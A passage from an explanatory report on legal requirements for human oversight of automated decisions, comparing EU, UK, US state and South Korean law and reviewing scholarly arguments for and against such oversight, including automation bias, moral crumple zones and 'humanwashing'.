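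Companies can also no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. They must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to such information as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

The CJEU tied this right to Article 22(3) because people need the explanation to put their case and contest the decision. But the judgment concerns decisions that are solely automated, so an employer that gives its recruiter a real role in each rejection may owe the applicant less explanation of the ranking than one that leaves everything to the program. Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for this by letting people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them.

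### Taking part in a decision and correcting a system

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both seem to require a human, but in different roles. On Baum and Laux's account, the wording of Article 22 most naturally calls for a gate, which they also call *constitutive* involvement. Article 14 calls for a switch that someone is prepared and able to use, which they also call *corrective* involvement.

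They argue that a well-run switch may protect people better than the gate. Suppose an employer requires the recruiter to confirm all 1,900 rejections. At three seconds each, she finishes in about an hour and a half. Every rejection depends on her confirmation, but it is hard to see how this benefits any applicant.

A second employer lets the program decide but holds the rejections for a week. During that week, a trained reviewer reads a random hundred of them, compares rejection rates by age and sex, and can stop the whole batch. No person reviews most applicants' cases, but if the program marks down everyone with a foreign degree, the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing and can stop all of those rejections at once.

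Baum and Laux count a review before the outputs take effect as real-time oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can still change the individual result. A monthly audit of rejections that have already gone out can only improve later rankings. In a third kind, which they call anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits in advance and revises them based on what the system does. For example, the limits might bar the program from rejecting anyone who holds a required licence. They expect this kind to matter more for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

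They argue from how the two arrangements work, without measuring either, and say only that the switch "may" protect better. They also judge Article 22 a little harshly, because they go by its wording. Under the 2018 guidelines, three seconds of clicking would not count as human involvement, so the first employer would be making solely automated decisions after all.

The second employer also has a legal problem, because nobody read 1,800 of its 1,900 rejections. These look like solely automated decisions, which the employer needs an exception to make at all. So the arrangement that better protects applicants as a group is the one that plainly falls under the prohibition. If the reviewer misses the applicant ranked 1,400th, that applicant has a claim under Article 22 but not under Article 14. To satisfy both laws, an employer would probably have to run the switch and also offer a proper individual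 review to anyone who asks.

### Has the EU amended Article 22?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change it but is still going through the legislative process.

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the text turned the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The conditions were largely the old exceptions, but the CJEU based part of its SCHUFA reasoning on the prohibition, and a court that starts from a permission might decide doubtful cases the other way.

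National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The country chairing the talks said in an April 2026 explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that its compromise kept the prohibition with limited exemptions.

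The compromise loosens the contract exception. According to the introduction to the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have taken it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one. This could matter a good deal in hiring. An employer with two hundred applications can't easily claim today that it needs a machine to reject people, since somebody could read all the applications in two or three days. Under the new wording, the fact that a person could do the work would not by itself defeat that claim.

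The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when the Parliament has its own position, and White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that it did not have one. The changes were still only proposals in mid-November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, described trade union research on what they would mean for workers. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to a June negotiating document, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but that now looks very unlikely for this one.

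### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles remove the general prohibition on significant decisions made by machine alone. Organisations may now make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and a restriction much like the old one applies only to decisions that use sensitive data. This is close to the conditional permission that EDRi feared for the EU.

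The Act defines "solely automated", which the EU left open. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. A recruiter who works from a ranked list therefore isn't meaningfully involved just by being present. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could make the test stricter or looser without a new Act.

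The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had explained the idea in its guidance on AI before the law changed. It expects reviewers to take an active part rather than routinely apply the system's recommendations. They should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors.

Without such involvement, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The regulator can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to court themselves.

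### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

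California's test for human involvement is unusually concrete. A business is exempt from the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. All three are necessary. The list resembles the abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make such abilities possible, while California exempts businesses that can show them.

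An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have come close to the SCHUFA ruling. The agency dropped that provision after heavy criticism from business, so a Californian lender that draws strongly on a score is outside the rules as long as a qualified person actually considers the case.

Businesses covered by the rules must give notice before they use the technology, explain on request how it worked in the person's case, and generally let people opt out. They can refuse an opt-out if they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. They can also refuse one for some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate, so a job applicant may get the notice and the explanation but be unable to opt out of being ranked. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals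 can't sue under them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was more like the EU AI Act. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions, including those about hiring, lending and housing, so it applied even to systems that only advise. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

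The new law covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so having a person sign off at the end should not be enough to avoid it. After an adverse outcome, people can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. That qualification may matter, because a company that has just rejected 1,900 applicants will presumably say that reconsidering them all is not commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can take it to court.

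### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's similar duties for high-risk systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, recruitment and loan screening. The definition doesn't mention human involvement, but under guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, a person's part in the final decision is a factor in whether a system counts as high-impact. A hiring tool that leaves the final choice to a recruiter may therefore fall outside the strictest duties.

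Businesses that offer such AI, or products and services based on it, must ensure that people manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, protect users, keep records and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The Act itself is much less specific than Article 14 about what the supervisors must be able to do. It doesn't list the abilities they need or expressly give them the power to override an output. An employer that only uses a hiring tool it bought may count as a user, in which case the seller keeps the duty of supervision.

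The ministry can investigate a business, order it to stop or correct a violation, and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. Korea's closer equivalent to Article 22 is in its Personal Information Protection Act, which since March 2024 has let people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them.

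| Law | What triggers it | What the human must be able to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score others draw strongly on | Before the decision: take a real part in it. Afterwards: intervene when the person asks | Data protection authorities; individuals in court |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Weigh the output and go against it; intervene on request | Information Commissioner's Office; individuals in court |
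| California: rules applying from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, change the decision | Privacy agency; attorney general |
| Colorado: law due to apply from January 2027 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Reconsider an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
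| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI in listed fields | Manage and supervise the system | Ministry of Science and ICT |

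## The case for human oversight

These laws differ on when a person must be involved, but all are based on the assumption that involving one does some good. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a computer system, MIDAS, to accuse claimants of fraud without human review. The system flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't reply, it charged them and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that a later audit found 93 percent of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed.

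This was not an experiment, so the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest. An error rate of 44 percent is also terrible. But the gap is large. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to fill, including correcting errors, taking over when a system breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, answering for the result, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Several of these have little to do with accuracy, so evidence that reviewers miss errors isn't enough to decide whether a law should require human reviewers.

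### Noticing what designers did not foresee

Alarms and other technical safeguards can detect only the kinds of failure their designers thought of, because someone has to decide in advance what will set them off. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. No fault alarm would sound, because the program is working as designed, but a doctor who knows the patient can see that the estimate doesn't apply.

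Welfare claims raise the same problem. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, mentions claimants whose hardship is undocumented. Ideally, the system would pass such cases to a person. But it may not detect that it can't handle a case, and even if it does, it may continue because it has no built-in way to hand the case over. Someone therefore has to monitor the system without waiting for an alert, and needs enough time and information to act.

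This argument requires the overseer to know something the system doesn't and to recognise when it matters, even if she performs worse than the system on average. A recruiter might rank two thousand applicants less well than the program does and still be the only one to notice that it has treated parental leave as unemployment. Experiments are needed to show how often people manage this, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which defends oversight, describes the results so far as mixed.

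### Someone who can listen and answer

Even if a program ranks an applicant correctly, the applicant may object that nobody heard them out. Crootof and colleagues connect this objection with the legitimacy of legal systems, in which people get to tell their own story. People can do that only if they know the account they have to counter. Someone who has lost a job or been refused parole needs to know the reasons for the decision to judge whether to accept it or how to contest it. Some programs can't give reasons, and people may not accept the reasons that other programs give.

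This argument concerns what people are owed, so it would hold even if human reviewers added nothing to accuracy. But it does require that the listener can change the outcome. A clerk who listens but can only repeat the program's answer has arguably made things worse, since the person has put effort into an appeal that could never succeed. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They recognise the awkward implication that adding a human could make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's reasons are bad.

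Being responsible for a result also requires more than being formally assigned to oversee it. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and was in control of her own actions. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. These perceptions don't establish what the participants were responsible for, but they seem consistent with Sterz and colleagues' account.

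Organisations sometimes hold people to account who lacked these things. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it, and showed in tiny type which station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to reporting that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows for a fairer result, because an overseer and the organisation that deployed the system can both be responsible for the same harm.

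### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They take the three requirements for moral responsibility, add a fourth, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets all four:

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that recommends university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard the recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
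- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, its risks and the likely effects of stepping in. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom, if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks. A racist overseeing university admissions could use the override to push down applicants of colour.

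The first three conditions correspond fairly well to the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act. The fourth has almost no equivalent there, because the Act regulates conduct and not motives. Yet employers do a lot to shape their staff's intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS report, performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

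On this view, an overseer's effectiveness depends largely on how her employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with ordinary ideas about good work, such as meaningful roles, engaging tasks and some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring overseers to explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but an overseer who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if she thinks she couldn't justify overriding it.

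Designers can also choose which cases reach a person. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability, say 95 percent. The program decides alone if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. The method helps with ordinary uncertainty but probably not with unforeseen cases, where the set may not contain the right answer.

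### Who watches a brain scan

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight from the perspective of the organisation rather than the individual, as a deliberate activity that aims to "sufficiently" reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They may work in different departments or organisations.

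The framework divides the oversight layer, which surrounds the task layer, into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. All three apply, for example, to an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans.

| Oversight | Who monitors | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's marks and scores for one patient, compared with the image and medical history | Override or ignore the output, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
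| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, disagreements and incidents across many patients | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained, change staff training |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

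Suppose the tool mistakes a harmless calcium deposit for a bleed. The radiologist compares the scan with an earlier one, overrides the alert and reports the mistake. She can't tell from one false alarm whether the tool has a wider problem, but a safety team can if it sees false alarms double after the hospital changes its scanners. The hospital can then limit the tool to certain patients. It needs both the radiologist and the safety team, because the team would usually be too late to help the first patient and the radiologist can't retrain the tool.

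The radiologist works in both layers here, since she makes the diagnosis and oversees the tool in real time. The framework describes roles, and one person can have several.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness:

1. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. If the scan never reaches the tool's server, the radiologist reads it unaided.
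2. *Error detection* means recognising a bad output and deciding whether to override it, as when she finds a bleed that the tool missed.
3. *Synergy* means correcting wrong outputs while relying on correct ones, up to the point of complementarity.

A hospital could have a radiologist take over from an AI system even if the two don't achieve synergy, so evidence that people and AI rarely achieve it doesn't show that a human backup is useless. To take over, the radiologist must still be able to read a scan without help.

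The paper also applies its template to hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery. In the hiring example, software transcribes and scores recorded interviews, and it makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language. The hiring manager gets a warning about such errors and can ignore the score. Filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That finding is useful, but the co-authors filled in the templates themselves, and the exercise did not measure whether oversight arranged this way prevents harm.

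### Planning for overseers who fail

Johann Laux, one of those co-authors, has argued separately that institutions should assume overseers will sometimes be mistaken, biased or self-interested. He takes this idea, called institutionalised distrust, from democratic theory. Citizens have reason to trust a government when it does not depend on its officials being good or wise.

The EDPS report sets out Laux's six principles for human oversight. An organisation should justify its use of an AI system in writing. Auditors and review panels should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check. Several people should share important decisions, and each oversight body should have a narrow mandate. People should be able to challenge failures in court. The organisation should also disclose how its oversight works, including the results of any tests of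 it. The principles can conflict, since replacing auditors regularly also means losing their experience.

Some existing practices already work on this assumption. In X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them. This directly responds to Bainbridge's worry about people watching for something that almost never happens. Where two people check a decision, the EDPS report distinguishes checking in sequence from checking in parallel, where neither person knows the other's answer and so can't be swayed by it.

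The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of this into working conditions, including a maximum workload per shift, authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, a record of every override, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. Deployers control most of these conditions. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

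### Why they would keep the requirement

Defenders of human oversight concede that it has serious limits. Gaube and colleagues say that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Overseers can add errors and biases, and using AI may erode the expertise they need. Real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, and people may have to set limits before the system runs. Crootof and colleagues think that if lawmakers carelessly place a person in the loop, that person is likely to be powerless or ineffective, or even to make errors worse.

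They still prefer to improve oversight, partly because removing the overseer leaves the remaining risks unchanged. Some failures also have causes that an organisation could fix. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS report describes excessive workloads, too little training and local managers who discouraged or even banned overrides. The scheme therefore provides little evidence of what trained advisers with time and authority would have done. Sterz and colleagues warn against abandoning oversight before anyone has said clearly what effective oversight is.

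The problem with this reply is that if every failure is attributed to a missing condition, no evidence could ever count against oversight. Sterz and colleagues' definition is open to this objection because an overseer has "sufficient" knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her aims, and they don't specify how effective oversight must be in a given setting. Gaube and colleagues' standard is less open to it because an organisation can find out whether harm became less likely or less severe.

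Improving oversight must then include the option of not using the system. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should stay out of production until its developers have dealt with the risks. Ben Green, a critic of oversight requirements, also wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. The dispute is therefore partly about what the law should allow while that evidence is missing.

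## The case that oversight requirements give false assurance

Some critics think the law should allow much less while that evidence is missing. They argue that requiring human oversight can do harm by reassuring people about systems that nobody can supervise. Green (2022) makes the fullest version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mostly about courts, police forces and welfare agencies.

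Green defines "human oversight" narrowly as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. In the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the definition covers the radiologist who reads a scan but not the safety team that looks for problems across many scans.

### Green's argument

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world about people's role when governments use algorithms. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, how well people could work with it. Green sorted the documents by what they require people to do, and argues that people can't reliably do any of it.

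Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that in the most controversial uses, such as criminal sentencing, a person already makes the final decision, so these laws don't apply. An organisation can also escape them by adding someone who approves everything. A right to human review afterwards puts the work on a person whom the decision has already harmed, and who may not know the right exists. (The SCHUFA ruling, which came the following year, weakens the point about escape, at least for companies whose scores other people draw strongly on.)

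Fourteen documents rely on staff's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. Police officers in London had that discretion when they used live facial recognition, but they judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants from programs that assess them before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

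The other seven, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act, ask for "meaningful" involvement. Green takes this to mean that people can disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Judges can already disagree, and it hasn't helped much. In some studies, explanations meant to aid understanding made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

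This evidence is serious but mixed. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. It is also hard to say when a judge's override is a mistake, because judges have to weigh more than the risk the programs predict. The racial disparities are much harder to defend on those grounds.

Green also argues that ineffective rules make it easier to adopt flawed systems. The main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing. The program scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The court worried about due process and about errors and bias in the scores. It relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems, and required a written list of concerns to accompany the score. Judges could use the score to inform parts of a sentence but not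 to determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this circular because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and if it isn't allowed to change any, there is no reason to show it to a judge. That argument seems slightly overstated, since a judge could give the score some weight without letting it decide the sentence. But the court did approve a program it distrusted because of a safeguard it had little evidence for. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough, and whether any program should affect a sentence. It is less clear how many agencies would have rejected their systems if they had been unable to cite human oversight.

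A defender of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of several requirements for high-risk systems, which must also be accurate, for example. A company could not lawfully sell a very inaccurate ranking program just because the recruiter can override it. Article 14 also requires *effective* oversight, which a person's mere presence would not satisfy. This is a good answer to the charge that the Act lets human oversight excuse a system's other faults, but the risk of false assurance remains because most providers will judge for themselves whether their oversight measures are effective.

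### Making the institution justify the system

Green proposes that governments adopt institutional oversight rather than simply remove the human and let the algorithm decide, or give up algorithms altogether. This approach puts the burden on the agency that wants to use the algorithm, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses should be ruled out however accurate the system is, and Green would include police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trust should rest on rigorous tests of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, and on openness about its code, training data and development.

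| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is good. Green therefore does not ask for more human involvement everywhere.

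The agency also has to show that people and the algorithm can work together. Researchers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the most promising arrangement on the staff who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep checking, for example by looking for racial disparities in overrides. A city council that wanted to use an algorithm to rank job applicants would have to show that its recruiters choose better with the ranking than without it, and that they notice when the ranking is wrong. If it couldn't show this, the recruiters would continue without the algorithm.

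In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and needs approval from the public or an elected body before it can start. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must give the council a public report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they took those comments into account, as they already do for new regulations.

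The proposal's vote can make a flawed system look legitimate, just as an override button can, although voters would at least know whom to hold responsible. Waiting for evidence also means worse decisions in the meantime if the algorithm would have done better than the staff, and Green cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants. The proposal is also meant for governments. A private employer has no council to vote on its hiring software, though it could still run the experiments.

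The AI Act has a few similar elements. It bans some uses outright, though Green thought the list in the 2021 draft was minimal. Public bodies must also describe their oversight arrangements in their Article 27 assessment, but they don't first have to win a vote or prove that the arrangements work.

### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight rules shift responsibility from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies that produced the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but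 the department's leaders had decided to use the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) had already named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even though they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. While driving the car, a modified Volvo, Uber's software also disabled Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped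 the car in time. The driver had designed none of this, but she was the one who faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter.

She may well have deserved some of the blame. Police believed that she had been streaming a television show, and she could have braked. Elish's concept concerns public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and it doesn't settle how much an operator is at fault in a case like this. But engineers had known for decades about the problem with sudden takeovers that Bainbridge described, so it was reasonable to ask why the company had made anyone's safety depend on one.

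Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while showing the technician an error message that suggested it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. This suggests that good records and a proper investigation would prevent some operators from being wrongly blamed.

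The AI Act helps a little here, since it requires logs and its fines apply to the provider and the deployer, not the recruiter. Her employer could still discipline her for missing a bad ranking. On Sterz and colleagues' account, whether she deserved it would depend on whether she had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm. Elish objects to responsibility without control, and an employer could answer that objection by giving the recruiter more control or holding her responsible for less.

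### Adding a person creates a new system

Engineers used to draw up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", known as MABA-MABA lists. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", in which lawmakers assume that a person and a machine together will have both the person's judgment of context and the machine's skill at repetitive work. But the combination is a new system that can fail in ways neither would alone. The person may lack the right training, the screen may not show what matters, or the machine may hand over control too late.

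Self-driving cars can hand control back to a human too late. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before a crash. The driver was formally in control at impact but had too little time to avoid it.

Investigators of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system and found that the system didn't give the pilots the information they needed. Boeing, which first blamed the pilots, had misled the regulator about the system, so the training materials included too little about it. Both planes had pilots, so a requirement to have them would not have fixed these problems, and neither would better pilots alone.

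Oversight can also fail because of the organisation around the person. Many American states require doctors to consult a program before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the program insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. She can override the score but has a strong reason not to, even if the patient has cancer and the program has mistaken several specialists' prescriptions for drug-seeking.

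Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say what a human reviewer is for before requiring one. They use police facial recognition as an example. If the reviewer is there to catch false matches, the law might require minimum accuracy, tests of how well people can intervene, training, and job security for reviewers who report problems. If the reviewer is there to slow surveillance down, a very efficient one would defeat the purpose. If the worry is that the police have too much power, they doubt a reviewer would help.

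They applied the same approach to the 2021 draft of the AI Act and found that nobody was really responsible for the human and the machine together. Deployers only had to follow the provider's instructions, not train the overseer or give her any authority. Article 26 of the final Act addresses much of this, but responsibility is still divided between provider and deployer. The provider supplies the recruiter's screen, while her employer sets her workload.

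None of this is an argument against human involvement itself. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, and they cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as areas where regulators have treated people and machines as one system. But they warn that this kind of regulation is detailed and expensive, and that in some cases another safeguard would be a better use of the effort.

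### Can the law require awareness?

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine Article 14's clause on awareness of automation bias. As far as they know, it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they think it will be hard to enforce.

A regulator can't observe awareness directly. It could look for the bias itself, but one bad decision rarely proves bias, which shows up across many decisions. Re-running a recruiter's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical option. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about the bias, or check the time stamps on the overseers' decisions. If a recruiter confirmed two hundred rejections in ten minutes, the time stamps would be fairly good evidence that she wasn't paying attention.

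A regulator also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the program selects four men and three women. The provider has said that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the program has failed the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context than on ratios like this. If the recruiter accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether she trusted it too much or judged it correctly.

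The clause also matches the causes of automation bias poorly. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training and screen design, among other things. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but while the provider controls the screen and the instructions, the employer controls most of the rest. Some useful measures, such as a lighter workload, don't raise awareness of the bias. A provider may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. It could also overcorrect and design a system that encourages people to reject good outputs, which would hurt the applicants who deserved to be selected.

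Laux and Ruschemeier offer the best reply to their own criticism. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not comply. They also think the training and support that Article 26 requires from deployers should cover automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes. This reading is plausible, though no court has had the chance to confirm it. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on the bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They are criticising a poorly targeted clause, and better standards could fix much of the problem.

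### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They compare its careless use to greenwashing, because both present a product in the best possible light and omit awkward facts.

The phrase comes from machines like those Sheridan studied. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the robot's moving parts. This is a real loop because the path returns to where it started, and engineers can extend it to include a person. Wilson and colleagues argue that most decision systems have no such loop. A hiring program, for example, ranks applications from thousands of people, but the ranking doesn't normally go back to steer the sources of the information.

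The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague in the loop usually means informing them without expecting them to do anything. A company can therefore say that a human is in the loop when that person receives information but controls very little, and customers may assume that the person has substantial control.

Wilson and colleagues allow one exception, for systems that learn from people's feedback as they go. A hiring program that adjusted its rankings according to whom the recruiter invited would create a genuine loop. But the loop would serve to improve the program, not to supervise it, and the program could learn the recruiter's prejudices along with her corrections. They also think such systems are far from ready for important decisions.

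A term can arguably be useful without being a good metaphor. Baum and Laux check whether a decision would still result without the person. Anyone can apply this test, and it doesn't depend on there being a loop. So Wilson and colleagues' point about missing loops seems less important than their point about missing evidence. Sales departments can still use the phrase loosely, even if an academic paper defines it precisely.

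They suggest some questions to ask whenever the phrase comes up. Does the person help to train the system, or take part in its decisions? If the latter, what effect is the person supposed to have, and has anyone shown it? The effect may even be negative. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Workday's promise about its customers' control isn't enough to answer these questions, but evidence from a few of those customers might be.

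### What better oversight could not fix

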